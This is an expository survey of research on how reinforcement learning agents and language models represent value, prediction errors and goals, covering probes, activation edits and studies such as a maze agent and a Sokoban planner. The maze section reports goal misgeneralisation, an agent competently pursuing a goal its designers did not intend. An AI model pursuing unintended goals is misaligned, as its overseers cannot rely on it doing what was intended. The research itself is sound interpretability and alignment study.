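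A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each token is an action and the text so far is the state. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compare two common ways of training such models by reinforcement learning. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses a critic to estimate future reward at each token. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each one by

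(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer scores 1.73 and each of the others scores −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same score, so the method never calculates an error for a particular step.

Many developers of open models dropped the critic because it took up memory and its estimates were unreliable, but critics are now coming back into use. In more than 1,200 training runs, Wei and colleagues found that PPO generally did better than GRPO when each update used few samples. GRPO often caught up when each update used many, though it needed more samples to do so on longer tasks. Some critics are also given a reference solution that the policy is not, so their estimates can contain information that the policy lacks.

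| Design | Value estimate after training | Prediction error after training | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | In the output | None required | No assigned place |
| Actor-critic | In the critic, if kept | None required | No assigned place |
| Goal-conditioned agent | In a value output or critic, if it has one | None required | In the input, if the agent follows it |
| Language model with a critic | In the critic, if kept | None required | In the prompt, if the model follows it |
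| Language model without a critic | No assigned place | None required | In the prompt, if the model follows it |

Any of these networks may also represent value or a target in its internal activity. Researchers could detect that representation only with a probe or an intervention.

Training without a critic may still involve value. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, argue that the calculation that adjusts the weights approximates how future reward would change if the model's internal state changed. That calculation does not run when the finished model writes text. *VIMPO* (2026) derives a value from how much more or less likely the trained model is than a frozen reference model to produce the same text, so reading the value requires both models.

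A recurrent network that receives its previous reward as an input can still compute a prediction error after training ends. Jensen trained such a network to choose between two options whose chances of reward changed from one episode to the next. With its weights fixed, the agent tried both options and settled on the better one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications*, Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe this as slow learning in the weights giving rise to fast learning in the network's activity. The fast learning might use a prediction error, but adaptation alone does not prove this.

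### Why value and policy can part

A deep Q-network can choose at random in proportion to a *softmax* of its action values:

P(left) = e^(Q(left)/T) / [e^(Q(left)/T) + e^(Q(right)/T)]

The temperature T sets how random the choice is. If T is 2 and the values of left and right are 10 and 8, the agent goes left 73% of the time. It does the same if the values are 2 and 0, because only the difference between them matters. The average value of the situation is about 9.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. An actor doesn't have to distinguish the two situations, but a critic does because it estimates this average.

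A similar result applies to how an actor learns. In the simplest methods, the reward multiplies the change in weights that would make the chosen action more likely. Training can subtract a *baseline* b(s) from the reward, and if the baseline depends only on the situation and not on the action, the expected change stays the same:

Σ π(a|s) b(s) ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) ∇Σ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a, the sums run over the actions, and ∇ (the gradient) measures how a quantity changes with the weights. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the baseline's contribution averages to zero.

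Suppose the agent chooses left and right equally often, for rewards of 10 and 8. The change in its preference for left is 0.5 × reward after a left turn and −0.5 × reward after a right turn:

| Baseline | After left | After right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | −4 | +0.5 |
| 9 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The baseline reduces noise in the policy updates without changing their average. It usually comes from a critic's estimate of how good a situation is, so the agent can still learn the right policy when that estimate is wrong. But many agents also use the critic's estimates in place of rewards that have yet to arrive, and errors in those estimates can then bias the policy.

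The baseline can also affect which policy the agent ends up with. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) simulated an agent trained with natural policy gradient to choose between rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. With a low baseline, most results look better than expected, so the agent strengthens whatever it happens to choose and can settle permanently on the 0.7. It sometimes settled there even with the baseline that minimised noise. The expected policy change at each step was the same with either baseline, but chance differences in early choices altered what the agent tried next. A critic that is deleted after training may therefore still have influenced the policy.

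Value information can also remain in the actor. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained agents on 16 video games, with the actor and critic either sharing a network or using separate ones. The separate actor's activity contained 37% more information about value than the shared network's, although it was not trained to predict value. The critic had apparently steered the agent towards situations that contained more information about value. The actor did not extract a larger share of the information available to it. A probe could therefore detect value information in an actor that does not use value to choose actions.

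### A goal code that predicts value but not action

Estimating value and choosing actions can also require different information about the goal. In *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026) studied agents in which a planner sends each subgoal, as a compressed code, to a controller that carries it out. The usual method learns this code by training a network to estimate value. Hyeon and colleagues compared this method with learning the code by training the controller to choose actions.

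An agent on a number line illustrates the difference between predicting value and choosing an action. If the agent is at 0, goals at +1 and −1 are both one step away and have the same value. A code that records only distance predicts value perfectly, but it is the same for both goals, so the agent can't use it to choose between moving right and moving left. A code that also records direction solves the problem, but learning from value doesn't guarantee such a code, since direction isn't needed to estimate value.

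Hyeon and colleagues call a code *action-sufficient* if

I(A; G | S, Z) = 0

I is mutual information, the amount of information one variable gives about another. The condition means that once the controller has the state S and the code Z, the full goal G gives no more information about the best action A. In a small grid world where this could be calculated exactly, success depended much more on how close a code came to meeting the condition than on how well it preserved value.

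They then tested simulated tasks that involved moving cubes. The value estimates were reliable, rising as they should along good routes to the goal. But when the experimenters supplied correct subgoals, the controller with the value-based code succeeded much less often than the one with the action-based code. When the planner chose the subgoals, switching to the action-based code raised success from 16% to 41% on one three-cube task and from 1% to 28% on a four-cube task. On a task with camera images, success rose from 5% to 53%.

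Even with the action-based code, this design reached only 42% on one two-cube task, while a simpler agent without a planner reached 69%. Giving the controller the complete subgoal preserves all the information it needs, but this worked less well than the action-based code, probably because the planner then had to predict many irrelevant details.

### Animal tests in a network with fixed weights

**Devaluation.** The devaluation test has no clear counterpart for an ordinary deep Q-network or actor. The experimenter can make a coin worthless by changing the reward, but these networks do not receive the reward as an input, so their behaviour cannot change without further training. Every such agent would look habitual, whatever it represented. Training with the new reward could change the behaviour, but experimenters test rats without reward to exclude that kind of learning.

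The devaluation test becomes possible if the agent can find out that the outcome is now worthless. A recurrent agent could collect a worthless coin earlier in the episode, and a language model could read about the change in its prompt. In an agent that stores rewards separately, the experimenter could edit the stored reward. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that model-based control and the successor representation can both explain sensitivity to devaluation, so passing the test would not prove that the agent plans.

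Moving the goal while keeping the reward equal has a clear counterpart in an artificial agent if the agent can see the goal or receives its location as an input. In the T-maze, moving the food from left to right swaps the values of turning left and right at the junction, from 0.9 and 0 to 0 and 0.9. The highest value is still 0.9, so the output of a probe for the target should change, but the output of a probe for the highest value should not.

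The experimenter also has to establish what the agent treats as the goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that agents facing unfamiliar objects tended to pursue those that shared certain features with their training goal. An agent that follows a red coin to a new place may be pursuing coins or red things, so the experimenter has to vary colour and shape separately to find out which.

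An experimenter can change the reward size while keeping the goal and the network's weights fixed only if the agent can tell how large the reward is, for example from a number on the coin that it learned about during training. Otherwise the experimenter has to train a second network, whose units may not correspond to those of the first.

Changing the reward can also change the policy. In a softmax policy with a temperature of 2, doubling the action values from 10 for left and 8 for right to 20 and 16 raises the chance of going left from 73% to 88%. Adding the same amount to both values leaves that chance unchanged, so an equal bonus separates value from policy better than doubling.

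Most artificial agents have nothing that corresponds to hunger or thirst. *Neural Networks With Motivation* describes networks that do, because they receive their current motivation as an input alongside the situation. Changing that input changes the action values without changing the weights. But motivation in these networks acts through value, so changing it does not separate "wanting" from value. A counterpart to the salt-lever experiment would also need a bodily state that the network never encountered in training, because otherwise the network may have learned a different value for each state.

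**Silencing a signal.** Researchers can set chosen units to zero, or replace their activity with activity from another situation, and then repeat exactly the same trial. This is more precise than optogenetics, but interpreting the result depends on how the agent is built. Deleting a separate critic after training does not change behaviour, though deleting it during training would. If the actor and critic share units, silencing the units that carry value may disrupt the policy only because they also carry other information.

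A network with fixed weights and no reward signal has no reward prediction error to silence. The closest counterpart to switching dopamine neurons on or off is to change δ during training and test the agent afterwards. Even when a network uses value to choose, changing the values may not change its choices. For example, lowering two action values from 10 and 8 to 2 and 0 would leave a softmax agent's choices unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between the values.

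## Recordings from deep reinforcement learning agents

Researchers have looked for values, plans and targets in the activity of agents trained on laboratory tasks, mazes, puzzles and simulated foraging. As in animals, these signals are hard to separate because an agent usually heads for the place with the most reward.

### Learning with frozen weights

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) trained recurrent networks on families of related tasks. At each step, the network received an observation, its last action and its last reward, and produced an action and an estimate of value. During training, prediction errors adjusted the weights, the role the researchers assign to dopamine. They then froze the weights, so any further learning had to occur in the network's activity.

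One test was the *two-step task*, which psychologists use to distinguish model-free from model-based choice. Suppose button A leads to a red room 80% of the time and to a blue room 20% of the time, and button B does the reverse. The agent presses A, happens to reach the blue room and finds a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to press A again, because A came before the reward, while a model-based learner becomes more likely to press B, which more often leads to the blue room. The frozen networks behaved like the model-based learner, although a model-free algorithm had trained them.

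The prediction errors were also model-based. Wang and colleagues calculated them from one trained network's value output and compared them with the errors of two standard algorithms, one model-based and one model-free. The model-based algorithm's errors accounted for 89% of the variation, and the model-free algorithm's almost none. In another simulation, the reward sometimes switched from one of two targets to the other. Once the network had discovered a switch at one target, the prediction error at the other target changed too, as it does in monkeys' dopamine neurons. Wang and colleagues suggest that dopamine neurons reflect a task's structure because they receive value estimates from a prefrontal network that has learned that structure.

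Like prefrontal neurons in monkeys, individual units encoded the last action, the last reward and the current value of a choice. Many also encoded the upcoming action, generally more strongly. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein raised the same problem about the striatum, where a signal for the animal's policy can look like a signal for value.

The model also provides another explanation for some optogenetic results. In one version, the network received the prediction error as an input in place of the reward. Raising or lowering this input, to imitate stimulating or silencing dopamine neurons, shifted the network's preference between two options much as the real manipulation had in rats. The weights were frozen, so the artificial error must have worked as information about recent rewards. A shift in preference within a session is therefore weak evidence that dopamine has changed the connections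 between neurons. The explanation is less convincing for Steinberg and colleagues' rats, which still responded to the lamp a day after their last stimulation.

### What later work has made of the theory

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, tested the theory in mice. The mice licked left or right for water, and the better side changed every 60 to 80 trials. Over many sessions, they became better at following these changes. For 30 sessions, the experimenters used light after every choice to block the strengthening of connections in the orbitofrontal cortex of five mice. These mice learned more slowly than five controls. In expert mice, blocking this strengthening did not impair trial-by-trial learning within a session, but inactivating the region did.

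This is the division between slow and fast learning that the theory predicts, but it does not establish that dopamine errors drive the slow changes. Unlike the mice, the artificial networks that Hattori and colleagues trained on the same task learned to check the neglected side occasionally. This increased their reward because an uncollected reward stayed available.

In a 2017 experiment described by Botvinick and colleagues, Francis Song and others trained a recurrent agent on a version of Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's juice task. The agent's units included counterparts of the monkeys' neurons for offer value, chosen value and chosen juice. Learning from reward can therefore produce separate signals for a reward's value and its identity without a designer building them in.

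Agents may learn some internal signals better from training objectives other than reward. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) gave a recurrent agent modules that learn by prediction. It reports a clearer representation of the agent's beliefs about what it cannot observe, though training took 30–40% longer.

### A maze network with a misplaced goal

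The easiest way to separate an agent's target from the reward is to study an agent that sometimes goes to the wrong place. Lauro Langosco and others trained such an agent to find a piece of cheese in thousands of mazes. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the trial. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 squares. When it was later placed elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes ignored it and headed for the top-right corner, and occasionally did neither. Heading for the corner is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

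Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, first tried to predict which way the agent would go. They used about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at a "decision square". The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close to the corner, and when the cheese was close to the decision square, measured either in steps or in a straight line.

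The straight-line distance to the cheese should not matter to an agent that plans efficiently, since walls block the direct route. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby helps trigger pursuit, although they are less certain about this effect than about the effect of the number of steps. If they are right, the cheese attracts the agent partly in the way a cue attracts a sign-tracking rat.

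### Channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activity forms 128 *channels*, each a 16×16 grid that corresponds to the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 with high activity at the position of the cheese. When they moved the cheese, the activity moved with it.

To test whether these channels affected behaviour, the researchers replaced the activity in all 11 with activity recorded in a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly by encoding the position of the cheese, but they also carry other information.

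The effect is much smaller when averaged over every square in a maze, because the agent has no real choice at most squares. In 30 mazes, the replacements changed the probabilities of the agent's moves by these average amounts:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels had a larger effect when their replacement activity came from a maze with the cheese in a different position. But even replacing them with activity from a maze with the cheese in the same position had a larger effect than replacing random channels. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these results are weaker than they would expect if the channels tracked only the cheese.

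### How well the edits redirect the agent

The most striking edit changed one number out of 32,768. Mini and colleagues set a single point in channel 55 to a high value, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze, even when the real cheese was elsewhere. At other times it ignored the edit. They measured the effect, in mazes without cheese, by the average probability of a correct step along the shortest route to the chosen square:

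P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₙ)^(1/n)

Here π₁ is the probability of taking the first correct step, and n is the number of steps. In 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average P of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the agent would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move about 1% of the time (0.647¹⁰ = 0.013). The agent can still arrive after a wrong move, so this figure understates its success, but the edits clearly bias the agent without fully controlling it.

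Edits worked less well for squares farther from the path between the agent's starting point and the top-right corner. Real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than any of these edits did, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

Mini and colleagues also calculated a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activity in a maze without cheese from its activity in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the network's activity made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the vector did not make the agent more likely to go there. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

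### A target, an object or a valuable place

Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as representing a goal. The channels could instead represent a conspicuous object, or a place where the network predicts reward. Redirecting the agent by editing the channels cannot distinguish these possibilities, because an agent that goes to cheese would change course whether the edit altered where it detects cheese, where it predicts reward or which location it has as its goal.

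The evidence so far suggests that the channels represent an object, probably registering where the cheese is and leaving later layers to determine whether the agent goes there. The agent sometimes ignores an edited location just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, which would be odd if the edit had set its destination. Removing the cheese vector has an effect similar to hiding the cheese, and adding it does not make the agent pursue the cheese more strongly, which it might if the vector represented the cheese's value.

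Researchers could use the existing network for a further test of whether a signal represents the agent's destination or the cheese. They could compare mazes that have the cheese in the same position but different walls, so that the agent goes to the cheese in some and to the corner in others. Only a signal for the destination should shift to the corner in the mazes where the agent goes there.

Testing for value requires a new network, because every piece of cheese in training was worth 10. Suppose researchers train an agent in mazes with two pieces of cheese, of which it can eat only one, and the colour of each shows its reward. The three kinds of signal should then behave differently:

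| Test | Object | Value | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal rewards, equally far away | Active at both | Active at both | Active only at the one the agent goes to |
| Both rewards double | No change | Increases at both | No change |
| One piece is worthless | Active at both | Active only at the good one | Active only at the good one |

A probe for the target would need a fair baseline. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), which examines whether agents learn the hidden state of a task, scores its probes by

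recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

where "majority" is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. If the agent goes left on 60% of trials, a probe with 80% accuracy has a recovery of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The same study then edits the activity along the direction the probe has found, and compares the effect with that of an equally large edit in a random direction. This comparison would show whether the agent responds to the target signal or to any disturbance of that size.

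### Agents with hidden goals

An invisible goal rules out the object explanation. In *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2023) simulated a classic test in which a rodent swims to a platform hidden under cloudy water. Their agent started at a random position in a square arena and earned a reward of 1 for reaching an invisible platform. In the version they studied most, its only landmark was a poster on one wall.

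They recorded from a layer of 16 units on the policy side of an actor-critic network. Some units, like place cells, were more active in particular places, and others, like the head-direction cells of rodents, were more active when the agent faced particular directions. Agents with more direction-sensitive units took direct routes to the platform more often, but the relation was weaker for place-like units.

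The place-like units need careful interpretation because of how Liu and Borisyuk mapped them. The formula in their paper for a unit's activity at point x is

a(x) = (1/N) × Σ zⱼ × exp(−dⱼ/20)

where zⱼ is the unit's activity at step j, dⱼ is the agent's distance from x at that step, and N is the total number of steps. The sum grows with the time the agent spends near x, but the formula divides by the same N everywhere. Suppose a unit's activity is always 1, and the agent spends 40 steps near the platform and 10 near a distant corner. The map will be about four times as high at the platform, although the unit does not distinguish the two places. Maps of rat place cells avoid this by using the average firing rate in each place.

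The platform also never moved during training, so a unit that is active near it could represent that part of the arena, the goal or a high expected reward. Moving the platform, as Sarel and colleagues moved the bats' landing site, would help to distinguish a unit that represents the place from one that represents the goal or expected reward.

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents to forage and survive in a large simulated world with lakes, predators and food that runs out. The agents saw only a small area around them, and their reward depended on keeping health, food, water and energy above half of the maximum. When placed in new worlds with their weights frozen, they first explored in widening loops and then returned directly to places where they had found food. They preferred food patches where they had eaten less and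 avoided those where they had met more predators. Agents without recurrent memory did much worse.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe this behaviour as planning-like. They trained decoders to predict an agent's past and future positions from the activity of its recurrent units, and compared the results with a baseline that used the average distance travelled. A decoder can beat that baseline even if the agent isn't planning, because an agent that keeps walking in one direction has a predictable future position. The researchers also trained some of the networks to predict the agent's current position, so position signals in those networks did not arise from reward alone.

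These agents receive their own hunger and thirst as inputs, so researchers could run a version of the hungry and thirsty rat experiment on them. Researchers could stop an agent midway between a familiar lake and a food patch, change only which need is greater, and see whether the decoded future position switches.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The best evidence for planning inside a model-free agent comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent agent that plays on an 8×8 board with four boxes and was not given a model of the game. Before each move, the agent runs through its network's three layers three times, in internal passes called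 "ticks".

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe used only the network's activity at that square. These probes performed far better than probes given the board itself, so the agent's activity contained information about its future moves that a linear probe could not extract from the board. Including the activity at surrounding squares helped little.

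The decoded moves usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. These paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when a route turned out to be blocked. In 1,000 puzzles, the experimenters made the agent wait for five steps before moving, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes predicted its later behaviour increasingly well over those ticks. During training, this information became readable at about the same time as the agent began to solve more puzzles when it had extra time before moving.

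To test whether the plans guide behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short and a long route. They edited the network's activity so that the probe would read "never" on the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they made edits of similar size using probes with random weights. The table gives the success rates over 200 puzzles of each type:

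| Layer | Agent's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits varied greatly in how often they changed the agent's route, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so disturbing the network was sometimes enough. Edits based on the trained probes were far more reliable. This is stronger causal evidence than anyone has for replay or theta sweeps, because the experimenters specified a route and the agent took it. However, the edits changed the agent's path but not its goal, since it still pushed the boxes onto targets.

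### Value and target in the same agent

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, looked for both value and the next target in an agent of the same design. They scored their probes by F1, which penalises both missed answers and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. The probe for the direction of each box scored 86.4, and the probe for the next target scored 54.3. Edits based on the box-direction probe changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 49.3% of cases, compared with 4.6% for the next-target probe. Counting success with any of the possible alternatives raised these figures to 82.5% and 13.2%.

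The agent may therefore have no separate signal that sets the next target, and its choice of target may exist only as the end of a planned path. The edits don't prove this, because they changed activity at only one square and left conflicting information elsewhere on the board. Taufeeque and colleagues also failed to find a value for each competing plan, and concluded with low confidence that the agent does not choose among plans by comparing their values.

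A later study of the same network complicates that conclusion. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan directly from 59 of the network's 96 channels, without a probe. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of puzzles the agent solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels does not explain the difference, because erasing 37 channels chosen at random from the 59 still reduced the share by 41.3%. Eight of the other 37 channels mainly marked the positions of targets, much as the maze network's channels marked the cheese.

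The path channels behave partly like action values. Targets produce positive activity that spreads back along a route, obstacles produce negative activity that erases it, and the stronger of two competing directions suppresses the other. But the activity does not follow the agent's training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for each step and adds 1 for putting a box on a target. Ignoring later rewards, a 10-step route is worth 1 − 1 = 0 and a 20-step route is worth 1 − 2 = −1, but the path channels do not represent this difference. The agent usually takes the shorter route because its plan grows by a few squares per tick, so the shorter path connects the box to the target first. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

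They suggest that the critic estimates value by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the agent's value estimate depends on its plan, and changing the estimate would not change the route. They also call the agent a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained network that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The evidence for internal planning is strong, but the experiments do not show whether the agent represents a goal separately from the target squares on the board and the paths that lead to them.

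None of these six studies of agents that navigate, forage or solve puzzles varied value and goal separately. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese, but this also changed its distance and therefore its discounted value. Song and colleagues' juice task did vary the amount and type of reward independently, but its agent chose between two offers and had no route to plan. In Sokoban, researchers could train an agent with a number on each target showing its reward, then give it one box and two targets equally far away. If the targets are marked 1 and 2, swapping the numbers should redirect the path to the other target without changing the value of the best plan. Doubling both numbers should raise the critic's estimate without changing the path.

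## Recordings from language-model and robot agents

The maze and Sokoban agents learned from reward. Language models learn mainly by predicting text, and many robot policies learn by imitating demonstrations, so their training does not always require an estimate of future reward. Four studies from 2026 nevertheless used probes to read such estimates, or the distance to a goal, from these models' activity.

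### "Value neurons" in a language model

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for a representation of value in language models solving mathematics problems. The value of a partly written answer is the chance that the model will reach the correct answer. Each layer's activity is a list of numbers, and the researchers call each position in the list a neuron.

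Their value probe is a small network that takes in one layer's activity and outputs a predicted value. They trained it by temporal-difference learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training changed only the probe, not the language model. The researchers then removed the input neurons the probe weighted least. With less than 1% of the neurons left, the probe still predicted success about as well as before. They named the remaining neurons *value neurons*.

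The predictions were only moderately good before the model began to write. Given one problem that the model would solve and one that it would fail, the probe scored the solvable one higher 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two tests. Using question length alone gave 62%, so the probe's scores may partly have reflected how hard a problem looked. On another set of problems, the probe was right more than 80% of the time in most cases once the model had finished its answer.

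To find out whether the model needs these neurons, Xu and colleagues set 1% of the neurons in a single layer to zero while a model with 7 billion parameters took a mathematics test. They repeated this in four layers:

| Neurons set to zero | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% |
| Neurons from a probe trained to predict the next token | 76.4% |
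| Neurons that a standard pruning method ranks as important | 65.8% |

In layer 2, where accuracy in mathematics fell to 37.0%, the researchers also tested factual recall. One recall score rose from 42.6% to 46.2% and the other fell from 27.2% to 24.2%. The researchers suggest that the neurons may be specific to reward, but this is a single dissociation, and general damage could also explain it, because errors accumulate over the steps of an answer. If zeroing the neurons lowered the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 93%, a one-step answer would still be right 93% of the time, but the success rate for a ten-step answer would fall from 90% to 48%. The researchers did not report recall for layer 5, where accuracy in mathematics fell to 1.2%.

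Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. Probes trained on different sets of answers might select different neurons, and the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activity. In layer 2, they compared the value neurons with four other sets of unusually large or influential components. Removing any one of these sets lowered performance by at most 9.4 percentage points, while removing the value neurons lowered it by 38.2, but they still consider the question open. They say Nell Watson's independent, pre-registered replication improved their understanding of the results, but they don't report what it found.

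A large drop in performance after removing neurons does not establish what those neurons represented. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports that masking a tiny group of neurons can make a language model's performance collapse. Even removing neurons chosen only for their large weights cut one of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's test scores from 0.748 to 0.108.

Xu and colleagues zeroed the value neurons, but this may not have removed the information about value. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) deleted the direction that a probe had found in a model's activity, then trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case. To find out whether the information was gone, Xu and colleagues would need to train a new probe on the other 99% of neurons.

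Reinforcement learning does not seem to have created the value neurons. In one model, about 44% of the neurons in the top 1% before that training were still in the top 1% afterwards, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

### A probe that predicts errors

Xu and colleagues trained a second probe to find *dopamine neurons*. They divided each answer into paragraphs and had the model complete the answer several times from the end of each paragraph. They used the share of correct completions as the value at that point, and the change in value from one paragraph to the next as the error. If 2 of 10 completions succeed before a paragraph and 8 of 10 succeed after it, the error is about +0.6.

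The probe learned to predict these errors from the model's activity, averaged over each paragraph. Again, a small share of the neurons was enough to make the predictions. The activity of one neuron in layer 5 peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when the model made a logical mistake. But across all the layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, the average rank correlation between predicted and calculated errors was only 0.28.

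The probe's predictions still improved accuracy on the mathematics test. Three models averaged 72.3% when the predictions were used to choose the best of four candidate paragraphs at each step, compared with 66.1% for random choice and 67.3% for the best of the other methods.

These findings do not show that the neurons drive learning in the model, because the researchers calculated the errors themselves and trained the probe to reproduce them, and the model's weights do not change while it generates text. The evidence that dopamine errors drive learning in animals comes from experiments that created or suppressed the errors and tested the animals later. A comparable experiment would alter the activity of the model's dopamine neurons after one step of an answer and test whether the model became more or less likely to take similar steps later in the same text.

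The design also does not separate error from value. Xu and colleagues trained and tested the probe only on paragraphs that changed the value by more than 0.3. A rise from 0.2 to 0.8 has a positive error and a high final value, and a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 has a negative error and a low final value, so a neuron that tracked current value would distinguish them as well as one that tracked error. A better comparison would be a rise from 0.2 to 0.6 and a fall from 1 to 0.6, where the errors differ but the final value is the same. Leaving out small changes also means the main test could not show whether the neurons, like biological dopamine neurons, do not respond when a step goes as expected.

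*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) provides stronger evidence that error-like signals can affect behaviour. Meta's open model Llama 3 70B performed reinforcement learning tasks within its prompt, so it could learn from rewards while its weights stayed fixed. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break the model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features resembled temporal-difference errors and action values, and changing them altered the model's behaviour in predictable ways.

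### Value that the model does not act on

An agent that chooses poorly may lack information about which action is better, or it may have that information and not use it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in three fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and two from the Qwen2.5 family.

In the first task, the model moved through a 5×5 grid towards a goal. It could see only the four neighbouring cells, but its prompt listed everything it had discovered. The researchers defined a move's value as the negative of the length of the shortest route left to the goal after that move, based on the map so far and treating unknown cells as open. A linear probe predicted the values of all four moves from the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything.

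The second task was WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model searches for a product that matches an instruction. WebShop has no map from which to calculate the value of a click, so Luo and colleagues let the model continue 40 times after each candidate click and averaged the final rewards. The probe compared the model's activity at two product names to predict which click would lead to the higher average reward.

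In many states the probe identified the better action while the model chose a worse one:

| Model | Grid | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 39.8% |

The reverse, in which the model chose correctly but the probe was wrong, occurred in at most 1.8% of grid states and in 8.3% to 12.7% of WebShop states. The models chose the better product only about half the time, partly because the researchers compared products that each model was inclined to click.

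A probe trained on correct answers might calculate values that the model does not. That is less likely here because the probe was linear, and so could do little calculation, and because it ranked moves correctly when a known obstacle made the straight route misleading. Another linear probe recovered the distance to the goal from cells all over the grid, including cells where an obstacle forced a detour. The activity therefore contained more than the positions of the model and the goal. Sajid and colleagues found a similar gap between encoding and use in mice. The medial prefrontal cortex encoded the correct response, but the mice hardly needed that region to respond correctly.

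### Two ways to push the choice

Luo and colleagues then tried to change the models' preferences by adding activity along the probe's direction. Adding the amount that should produce the desired change in value had little effect. Larger additions worked at some layers, but not consistently.

Their alternative, *Natural Value Transport*, starts with changes in activity that accompany real changes in value. For the grid, the researchers made pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was blocked or free. They recorded the change in activity, Δh, and the change in the four decoded distances, Δv, and fitted a matrix B so that

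Δh ≈ B × Δv

To make one move look better than another, they multiplied B by the desired change in distances and added the result to the model's activity. For WebShop, they fitted B to the differences between pairs of products.

A simple example shows why the two methods can differ. Suppose a better move raises the activity of two units, X and Y, by 1 each, but the model's choice depends only on Y. A probe can predict value perfectly from X alone, and shifting the model's activity along that probe's direction then changes X but not the choice. A direction learned from natural changes in activity includes both units, so shifting along it affects the choice.

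The natural direction shifted preferences towards the better action more consistently, mainly in the later layers. Neither random directions of the same strength nor a version with the learned relation scrambled showed this pattern. Jiang also found that a variable is easiest to read in one layer, but deleting it does the most damage in a different layer.

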